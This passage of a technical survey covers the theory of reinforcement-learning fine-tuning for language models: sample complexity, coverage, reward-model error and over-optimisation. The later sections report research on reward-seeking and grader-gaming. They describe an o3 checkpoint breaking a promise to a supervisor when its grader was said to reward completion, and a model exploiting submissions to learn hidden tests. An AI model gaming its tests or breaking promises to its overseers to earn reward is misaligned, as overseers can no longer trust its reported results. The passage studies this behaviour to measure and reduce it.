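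Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters with supervised fine-tuning, which reached 83% on GSM8K, and with reinforcement learning, which reached 91%. The bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is the same for both. At this size, supervised fine-tuning barely improved accuracy even on its training problems, so the difference in scores comes from how well each method fits the training data.

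They suggest that example answers contain many details irrelevant to the task, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. In the example run, that is at most 160,000 bits for one pass through the prompts, compared with 112 billion bits in the stored model. The 160,000 figure can't be used in the bound, because rebuilding the model from its rewards would also require the training prompts, which the bound doesn't allow. Even with 160,000 bits, the limit on the gap would be 2.4.

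### Whether uniform convergence is the right tool

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that better counting may never bring such bounds close to what happens in practice. In their simplest example, each input to a linear classifier has a signal, which determines the correct label, and a long vector of random noise. Gradient descent learns the signal but also stores traces of the noise in the training inputs. The classifier is still almost always right on fresh inputs, because their noise is nearly unrelated to the stored traces.

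Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while leaving the signals and labels alone, produces a dataset that was just as likely to be drawn as the original. The classifier gets every input in this new dataset wrong, even though its error on fresh data is close to 0. A uniform bound has to cover such pairs of classifier and dataset, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1 between the two errors. This remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces from typical data. A language model might likewise solve almost all fresh problems and fail on one particular list of 10,000 that the developer could equally well have drawn.

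Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that the method can still work indirectly. They replace the trained classifier with a similar one that lacks the harmful details, such as the stored noise, and belongs to a class with a small uniform gap. They then bound the difference between the two classifiers separately, which gives a useful guarantee for the original in examples like Nagarajan and Kolter's.

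Zhu and colleagues' student resembles such a replacement, since it imitates the teacher and belongs to a much smaller class. But their guarantee covers only the student. To extend it to the teacher, a developer would have to show that the two perform almost equally well on fresh prompts. The developer would need held-out prompts to show this, and could use them to test the teacher directly.

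## Counting the responses that must be tried

Suppose a task has one prompt, and every response is a string of 20 tokens, each either 0 or 1. One of the 1,048,576 possible strings earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The policy class contains one policy for each string, which always writes that string, so ln|Π| is about 14. The reward, the response length and the class all have small finite limits. There are no new prompts to generalise to, so every policy's average reward in training equals its true average.

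Each failed try rules out one string and gives no information about the others, so a learner that doesn't know the string needs about 524,000 tries on average, even if it never repeats one. For a class of this size, the union bound shows that about 3,500 prompts are enough to put the empirical maximiser within 0.1 of the best policy. That figure counts prompts rather than rollouts, and 3,500 rollouts would find the string only 0.3% of the time.

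The starting model can greatly shorten the search. If it writes the string 1% of the time, sampling from it takes 100 tries on average, and 299 tries give a 95% chance of success. A more informative reward also helps. If the reward were the share of correct tokens, the learner could change one token at a time and would need at most 21 tries. The reward range, the length limit and the policy class are the same in all these cases, so they can't determine how many responses the learner has to try.

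### The worst case

Jia and colleagues cite a general limit of this kind, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps, there is a policy class for which every learner needs on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, S·A} / ε²

samples to come within ε of the best policy. For text, A is the size of the vocabulary, H is the response length, and a state is the prompt plus the text so far. In the hidden-string example, the smallest of the three terms is about a million. The factor 1/ε² comes from noisy rewards, which the example doesn't have. For the example run, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest term is a number with about 38,500 digits.

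No much better worst-case bound is possible, because simple methods, such as testing every policy in turn, nearly match each of the three terms.

Because |Π| appears here without a logarithm, even a class small enough for an informative guarantee can be hard to search. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter has 2²⁰⁸ settings, so the no-free-lunch theorem would still allow a search to take 4 × 10⁶² tries. Their run needed far fewer because the model already solved 76% of the problems.

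### Spanning capacity

Some large classes are easy to search. Suppose each policy writes 1 after one particular text and 0 after every other text. In the hidden-string task there are 1,048,575 texts after which a policy chooses a token, so this class is almost as large as the original one, and ln|Π| is again about 14. But each policy writes only zeros until it reaches its special text, so it can reach that text only if the text is empty or all zeros. The policies in this class can therefore write only 21 different strings, one with no 1s and twenty with a single 1. Trying those 21 is enough to find the best policy in the class.

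Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity, which distinguishes these two classes. It is the largest number of state–action pairs that at least one policy in the class can reach at a given step, taken over all steps and all environments with no randomness. It is 1,048,576 for the original class and 21 for the second. Each rollout visits only one of these pairs at that step, so if the reward is hidden at one of them, the learner may have to check them all.

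If a learner can use a simulator to return to any state it has seen, the spanning capacity C determines fairly closely how many samples the learner needs. Jia and colleagues prove that this number lies between about C·ln(1/δ)/ε² and H·C·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε². The same bounds hold for ordinary rollouts when the environment's transitions are deterministic. Transitions in plain text generation are deterministic because adding the same tokens to the same prompt always produces the same text.

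With random transitions, a small spanning capacity is no longer enough. Jia and colleagues describe an environment with 2^(2H) combination locks, where each rollout starts at a random one. In a small share of the locks, following the right sequence of H choices raises the chance of a reward from a half to three quarters. A learner with a simulator could return to one lock and experiment, but with only rollouts it almost never sees the same lock twice. The number of rollouts it needs can then grow exponentially with H, even though the spanning capacity grows much more slowly. An agent working on a live website may face a similar difficulty, while an agent whose environment restarts from a saved copy is closer to a model generating plain text.

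Jia and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, such as a language model that always picks its most likely token. If such a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and fine-tuning can make it write any 100-token answer to a given prompt, its spanning capacity is at least 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. So the structure of the policy class is unlikely to make the search feasible for a large model.

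### A hidden direction

The hidden string is hard to find because its reward has no pattern. But a simple pattern may not help either, as Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, show. In one of their examples, the learner picks a point a in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and receives

max(⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9, 0),

where θ is a hidden direction of length 1. This is a neural network with a single unit. The reward lies between 0 and 0.1 and has no noise, and the learner knows everything about it except θ. But a point on the surface of the ball earns nothing unless it lies within 26 degrees of θ. In three dimensions, a random point on the surface earns a reward 5% of the time. In 10 dimensions it does so about once in 12,500 tries, and in 20 dimensions about once in 72 million. After the first success the rest is easy, because the reward is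 linear there and about d nearby tries reveal θ.

For the general proof, Dong and colleagues replace 0.9 with 1 − ε, so that the best point earns ε. They choose many candidate directions, intending them to be so far apart that no point earns a reward under more than one. Each try then rules out at most one candidate, as in the hidden-string example. They conclude that the number of samples grows at least like (1/ε)^(d−2). However, the spacing in their proof is too small to keep the rewarded regions from overlapping. A wider spacing gives a lower bound of about (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), which still grows exponentially with d.

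The same construction makes the eluder dimension of one-layer networks exponential in d. The fast-rate bound for KL-regularised learning by Zhao, Ye and colleagues depends on this dimension, so it can be very large when the reward class consists of neural networks. Exploration bonuses do not solve this problem in general. Dong and colleagues prove that a learner that always tries the action with the highest reward it still considers possible may need exponentially many tries if its reward class includes two-layer networks, even when the true reward is linear.

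They suggest aiming for a local maximum instead, and give an algorithm that finds one efficiently under smoothness conditions. This doesn't help in the hidden-direction example, because every point in the interior of the flat region is already a local maximum with a reward of 0.

### What the starting model contributes

Language models rarely begin with a blind search. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much the starting model saves. They count two costs separately: the number of rewards a learner requests and the number of responses it generates. They assume that every policy has the linear-softmax form

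π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d fixed features of the prompt and response. This describes, for example, a network in which only the last layer changes. They also assume that the class contains the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, which is true if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

A passive learner samples from its current policy, observes the rewards and updates, without deliberately trying unfamiliar responses. For a standard method of this kind, Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of reward requests, on the order of

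min{C, exp(R/β)},

where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy and R is the reward range. The KL penalty already keeps C below exp(R/β). In the hidden-string example with β = 0.05, C is about a million if the starting model writes every string equally often, and about 100 if it writes the right one 1% of the time. These are roughly the numbers of tries that sampling from the starting model takes.

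An active learner chooses responses for the information they provide. Foster and colleagues cite a method that needs only about d²/ε² reward requests, ignoring constants and logarithms, however poor the starting model is. With d = 20 features and an error of ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 requests. The method needs so few because the features let the reward of one response help predict the rewards of others. In the hidden-string example, the reward of one response doesn't help predict another's, so the learner would need about a million features to represent every possible reward, and d²/ε² would exceed the number of requests needed to try every string.

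Even when the features help, the learner still has to generate the responses it wants to test. Foster and colleagues prove this with one prompt and one hidden response that is unlikely under the starting model. The learner sees a response's features only after sampling it, so it must either search the d-dimensional parameter space for a policy that writes the hidden response, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about C samples. With β = 0.05 and at least 8,000 features, the lower bound is on the order of C or 22,000 generated responses, whichever is smaller. A learner can avoid this bound only by requesting rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

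The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves both limits. It generates many pairs of responses from the starting model but collects rewards only for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier data don't cover. The number of rewards it needs therefore stays moderate, while the number of responses it generates grows with C. The trained policy also has to sample up to about C responses from the starting model for each answer, so weak coverage still increases computation after training. If the value of every partial response is also linear in known features, a related algorithm can explore token by token. The computation it needs depends on probability ratios for single tokens, which are much smaller than those for whole responses.

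Making fewer reward requests is useful when each one needs a human judgement or a slow formal check. In the example run, most of the compute goes to generating responses and little to checking them, so the lower bound that involves C matters more.

Learning can be fast once the starting model covers good responses well enough. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a method that repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, collects preferences and updates the policy. If each batch is larger than a threshold set by coverage, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, because every update makes good responses more common in the next batch. The total number of samples needed to reach error ε grows like C·ln(1/ε), compared with C/ε² for a learner that keeps sampling from the starting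 model. C is a feature-based version of the coverage coefficient, which can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the method needs 300 samples instead of 40,000. But the total is still proportional to C, so the method needs a long search when the starting model is poor. The proof again assumes linear-softmax policies and a class that contains the best one.

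### When the gradient almost vanishes

Su and Wu leave open whether training finds the empirical maximiser, and gradient methods can be very slow even without sampling noise. Suppose each string in the hidden-string example has its own trainable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the learner follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If the other strings share the remaining probability equally, the probability p of the right string grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². Reaching 50% takes about 108 units of training time if p starts at 1%, and about a million if it starts at one in 1,048,576.

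Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens more generally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure the variance of the reward among the responses the policy writes to a prompt, which is p(1 − p) for a pass-or-fail reward. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance over the training prompts, so if that average is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times as long. The actual slowdown can be much worse, as in the hidden-string example. The theorem covers ordinary language-model policies but assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate.

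An accurate reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a less accurate reward with more variance could produce better results than training on the true reward.

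A gradient estimated from a finite number of rollouts can be exactly zero, as it is in GRPO when every rollout in a group fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode of training with verifiable rewards.

*Small Steps No More* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient methods in the simplest case, where a learner repeatedly chooses among K actions and has one trainable score for each. It proves that the learner's probability of choosing the best action converges to 1 for any constant learning rate. After an initial period, the error shrinks at a rate of about ln(T)/T over T steps, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that period can last.

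That period can be long. In simulations with four actions, Mei and colleagues ran the method ten times at each of four learning rates, for a million steps per run. All the runs at learning rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best reward at the end. The proof also requires every action to have a different average reward. The hidden-string example violates this condition because 1,048,575 strings all earn 0. Mei and colleagues leave the case of ties open. Their version of the algorithm makes no update when the reward is 0, so in this example it would keep sampling from the starting model until it produced the right string by chance.

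### Does training find new responses?

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning extends what the starting model can do by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the starting model matches the trained model when k is large, training has mainly raised the probability of solutions that the starting model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues reported this in 2025. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), they found that the starting models overtook the trained ones once k reached the hundreds. With up to 1,024 samples, only 0% to 1% of the problems on two maths tests were solved by the trained model but not by the starting model. But a large k may overstate the starting model's ability. Answers on one of these tests, AIME 2024, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

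A smaller experiment avoids much of this difficulty. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that always picked its most likely token got 29 grade-school maths problems wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the original model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%, so the correct responses were not rare.

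Yang compared 20 published models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they were trained from. Much of the improvement under tight token limits came from finishing within the limit. On a set of physics problems with a 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, training mainly made them answer correctly more often on problems they could sometimes solve.

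To measure new abilities, Yang looked at problems for which the starting model finished eight responses and got all of them wrong. The trained models' score on these problems, minus the starting models' score on the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the overall score on any test set. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang therefore resampled or read the responses to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these apparent advances.

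Training can also make success rarer on some problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from a different task, writing formal specifications of what programs should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on this task. With up to 256 samples on each of 300 test problems, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one. The starting model probably succeeds on less than about 1% of attempts at most of those 33. But the gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 samples, so the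 starting model might solve some of them with more attempts. *AuXSpec* also cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged training expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak.

These gains are consistent with the lower bounds, because the hidden-string example has only one prompt, whereas a real model can learn a method on easy problems and apply it to harder ones. Suppose twenty prompts ask for the first token of the hidden string, then the first two, and so on. A learner that remembers the tokens it has found needs at most two tries per prompt, or 40 in total. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on a similar idea, using pass@k to sort problems into those the model can already solve, those it can barely solve and those it never solves.

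The evidence suggests that training usually amplifies responses the starting model already gives occasionally, and that it sometimes makes very rare responses common when related problems help the model reach them. The 2026 experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

### Measuring the search before training

A developer can estimate how hard the search will be by sampling from the starting model. The table shows what different success rates mean for a run with 16 rollouts per prompt, if the rate doesn't change during training.

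| Success rate on a prompt | Average rollouts until a success | Groups of 16 with no signal | Chance of a success in ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.003% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 19% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98% | 15% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 0.02% |

For the example run, testing 500 randomly chosen prompts with 256 rollouts each would take 128,000 rollouts, fewer than one pass through the training list. If all 256 fail on a prompt, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1.2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 rollouts, all of them failures. The developer should use the same instructions, sampling settings and length limit as in training, and should count truncated responses separately from wrong answers.

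The same rollouts can also be used to estimate pass@k for smaller k. If c of n rollouts are correct, the estimate is the share of all groups of k rollouts that contain at least one correct rollout. For example, with 2 correct rollouts out of 64, pass@16 is about 44%. To save computation at large k, a developer can draw extra samples only for problems the model hasn't yet solved, as *AuXSpec* did.

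During training, the developer should log the share of groups in which every rollout fails and, separately, the share in which every rollout succeeds. Both kinds of group give GRPO no signal, but only the all-failure groups suggest that the run is missing good responses. The developer should also track individual prompts over several passes, because a prompt with a 1% success rate fails on every rollout in most groups but still succeeds occasionally.

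Suppose the model never succeeds on 20% of the training prompts, whether before, during or after training. The best policy in the class might solve every training prompt, and the trained model's average on those prompts would then be at least 20 percentage points below the highest possible average. Adding training prompts would narrow the gap between performance on training prompts and performance on new ones, but it would reduce this shortfall only if the added prompts taught the model something that made success on the unsolved prompts more likely.

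## Which reward the guarantee is about

If a run has enough prompts and its search succeeds, the trained policy earns close to as much reward as the best policy in the class, on prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. This reward is the one the training software computed, and bounding it doesn't make it match the intended one. If a reward model favours long answers, applying a sigmoid keeps its scores between 0 and 1, but long answers still score higher.

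Let r be the reward used in training and r\* the reward the developer intended, both between 0 and 1. J(π) and J\*(π) are the average rewards of a policy π under r and r\*, respectively. Su and Wu's theorem covers only J.

### How a reward error becomes a loss

Tang and colleagues bound the difference between J and J\*. This difference is the average of the reward model's error, e = r − r\*, over the policy's own responses. (A KL penalty is the same under both rewards, so it cancels.) But developers usually train the reward model on responses from earlier models, and it may be much less accurate on the new policy's responses.

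Let w be the probability of a prompt and response under the policy, divided by their probability in the reward model's training data. Weighting the data by w gives the policy's average:

J(π) − J\*(π) = E_data[w·e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|J(π) − J\*(π)| ≤ √E_data[w²] · √E_data[e²].

The first root is a shift factor, which equals 1 when the policy's responses match the reward model's training data and grows as the policy moves away from them. The second root is the reward model's root-mean-square error on those data. If the policy produces only responses that make up 1% of the data, in the same relative proportions, w is 100 for those responses and 0 for the rest, so the shift factor is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. An error of 0.05 then allows a loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1.

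A loss that large can happen. Suppose 99% of the responses in the data have a true reward of 0.9 and are scored correctly, while the other 1% have a true reward of 0.5 but are scored 1. The root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. A policy that maximises the training reward writes only the overrated responses. It scores 1 in training, but its true reward is 0.5, which is lower than that of the model that produced the data.

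The bound concerns the value of a single policy, so comparing the trained policy with the best one under r\* requires applying it to each. If their shift factors are 10 and 4, an error of 0.05 means the trained policy can fall up to 0.7 short of the best one, even if training maximises r perfectly.

Tang and colleagues note that developers usually can't measure this error directly, because preference labels only compare responses. Collecting more labels may not eliminate it. Nika and colleagues study linear reward functions and find that, if no function in the class matches the true reward, the error bound for learning through a reward model includes a constant term that more labels don't reduce.

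A KL penalty limits the shift factor, but only loosely. Suppose a run with β = 0.1 includes a problem the model can't solve, and the checker wrongly passes one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses. By the reweighting formula, the best penalised policy writes such responses half the time, so its average reward on this problem is 0.5, though it never solves it. The checker's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.0067, but the shift factor is 74, the largest possible for the penalised optimum at this β.

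### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and others, calls a data distribution "safe" if low error on it guarantees a good policy (summarised in Fluri 2025). Specifically, every reward model with an average error below ε on that data must lead to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward, on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1.

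Every distribution that gives all responses some probability is safe if ε is small enough, but the required ε is roughly proportional to the probability of the rarest response. In the hidden-string task, with data spread evenly over the 1,048,576 strings and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues prove that this kind of limit is tight to within a factor of √2.

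For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy writes only responses that make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those responses the top score and score everything else correctly. Its average error is then below ε, but training on it can produce the bad policy. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space are so rare in the data that overrating them hardly affects the average error.

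Collecting different data may not help. If the average error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share any responses, then every data distribution is unsafe, because it gives at least one of them a share of ε or less. For an average error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough, perhaps one for each unusual style of harmful answer.

With a KL penalty and a small enough error, the trained policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference model, unless the reference model is already the best policy for the penalised objective. For a fixed error, though, the negative result still holds. If, for every prompt, the reference model assigns a low enough probability to at least one bad response, the data it generates are unsafe, whichever prompts the developer labels.

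In this last result, the learned reward can be as high as necessary to overcome the penalty. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 gives some protection. At β = 0.1, if the reference model writes bad responses once in a million attempts, the best penalised policy writes them at most 2.2% of the time. The protection is weak for more common responses, such as the one-in-22,000 response above, and disappears without a penalty.

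Fluri and colleagues show that training without a penalty is safe exactly when the data distribution satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward function, so they are useful only in small examples. All these results also describe the worst case. They show that some reward model with low error would lead to a bad policy, but not how often real training produces one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case.

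### The course of over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what typically happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of several samples, the gain in gold score was approximately d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

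Fu and colleagues' runs with an untreated reward followed the same pattern, with another language model as the judge. In both cases, the trained reward alone wouldn't have revealed the decline because it was still rising. A developer can find the peak only by scoring checkpoints with something closer to the intended reward.

### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Prompts can differ at two points: between preference labelling and reinforcement learning, and between reinforcement learning and use.

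For the first, Tang and colleagues show that the shift factor is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. If 10% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the reinforcement learning prompts are about code, and the mix within each topic is the same, the prompt factor is about 1.7. With a policy factor of 10 and an error of 0.05, the loss can be at most 0.83, compared with 0.5 if both sets of prompts had the same distribution.

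The second difference matters even when the reward is exactly right. A policy that solves 80% of algebra problems and 20% of geometry problems scores 74% on a training mix that is 90% algebra and 10% geometry, but 50% on an even mix. A developer who knows that users send an even mix can reweight the training results, but each geometry problem then counts five times. For a single fixed policy scored on 10,000 prompts, the 95% margin given by Hoeffding's inequality widens from 1.4 points to 6.8.

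Reweighting is impossible for topics missing from the training prompts. If those topics make up 20% of users' prompts and the policy solves 70% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

Performance on new kinds of prompts is often much better than this worst case. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations from health, science and education. They tested more than 50 benchmarks outside the training distribution, and the improvement carried over to most of them. But agents trained on sequences of tasks often pursue unintended goals outside those tasks. Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, training agents on over 100 task sequences and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar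 environments. Neither outcome follows from the learnability theorem, which assumes that new prompts come from D.

### Policies that earn the same reward

Many policies can have the same average reward. If two policies tie for the highest average reward on the training prompts, both count as successes under Su and Wu's definition. But they may behave differently in ways that the reward doesn't measure, or on prompts that training didn't include.

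The starting model and the optimiser then influence which policy the run produces. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a task with two equally rewarded methods, where training amplifies the model's initial preference. For example, suppose a softmax over three scores gives method A a probability of 20%, method B 10% and failure 70%. Exact gradient ascent raises each method's score in proportion to its current probability, so by the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, it uses A about 75% of the time and B about 15%. The best KL-penalised policy would instead keep the original two-to-one ratio, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

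A behaviour can also spread because it tends to accompany success. Suppose half of a model's programs contain comments, and 60% of these pass the tests, compared with 40% of the others. An update that doubles the probability of passing programs relative to failing ones raises the share with comments from 50% to 53%, although comments don't affect the test results. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts such changes with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulation with GRPO, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, as the equation predicted. A trait couldn't spread if none of the available responses had it.

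*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a real training run. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning partly predicted its frequency afterwards, and adding its reward advantage improved the prediction. A rare behaviour can spread quickly. If its odds grow by 5% per batch, it goes from 1% of responses to half of them in 94 batches.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which one policy does what its developers intend and another does whatever it predicts its grader will reward. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour throughout training, the two policies can give the same responses and earn the same rewards. More varied training prompts may not distinguish them, because the second policy scores well wherever it predicts the grader correctly.

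To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though breaking the promise would let it finish. The models came from early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

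| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint was also more likely than the early one to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotes. The model's relative sensitivity to the preferences of users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

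The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find the effect when it repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards.

More varied training may favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* argues this using a toy model, in which a habit that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced everywhere. In the model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. It likewise predicts that, with the same compute, more varied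 training favours strategies that work across environments. If this is right, adding new kinds of prompts could reduce prompt shift but make reward-seeking more likely.

### How far checks and fresh labels help

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model, which avoids the errors that come from learning a reward from labels. Passing the check can still differ from doing the task. On the example run's maths problems, the checker may pass a right answer reached by wrong reasoning or reject a correct answer in an unusual form. If the developer only cares about final answers, r and r\* may be almost the same.

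The gap can be wider for software tasks, where the tests cover only some of what the user wants and the model may be able to interfere with them. Højmark and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

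Tang and colleagues point out that when the reward is learned, collecting labels on responses closer to the current policy's lowers the shift factor. They don't calculate how many labels this takes, but it follows from the definition that if a share c of the reward model's data is the current policy's responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, w can't exceed 1/c and the shift factor can't exceed 1/√c. The table assumes that the retrained reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the combined data.

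| Share of data from the current policy | Largest shift factor | Largest difference between J and J\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

Even a modest share of fresh data therefore helps a lot, if the reward model fits that data well. But the limit applies only to the policy that generated the responses. Further training against the new reward model changes the policy, so the developer then needs new labels. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the policy is near the best one under r\*, because the data may still lack the best policy's responses.

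A developer who only wants to know how well the final policy performs doesn't need the shift factor. They can have careful graders score its responses to fresh prompts, which measures J\* as precisely as an ordinary held-out test measures J. If the reward is verifiable, they can also check a random sample of passing responses. If all the passes in a sample of 500 are genuine, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of passes are false.

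These figures assume that the graders can recognise what the developer intended, and they still apply only to prompts like the ones tested. Graders also can't distinguish a policy that follows the developer's intentions from one that behaves well because it detects a grader. Højmark and colleagues' test can reveal the difference, but it requires training two altered copies of the model, each on about 20 million tokens of documents. Its result also applies only to the kinds of task they tested.
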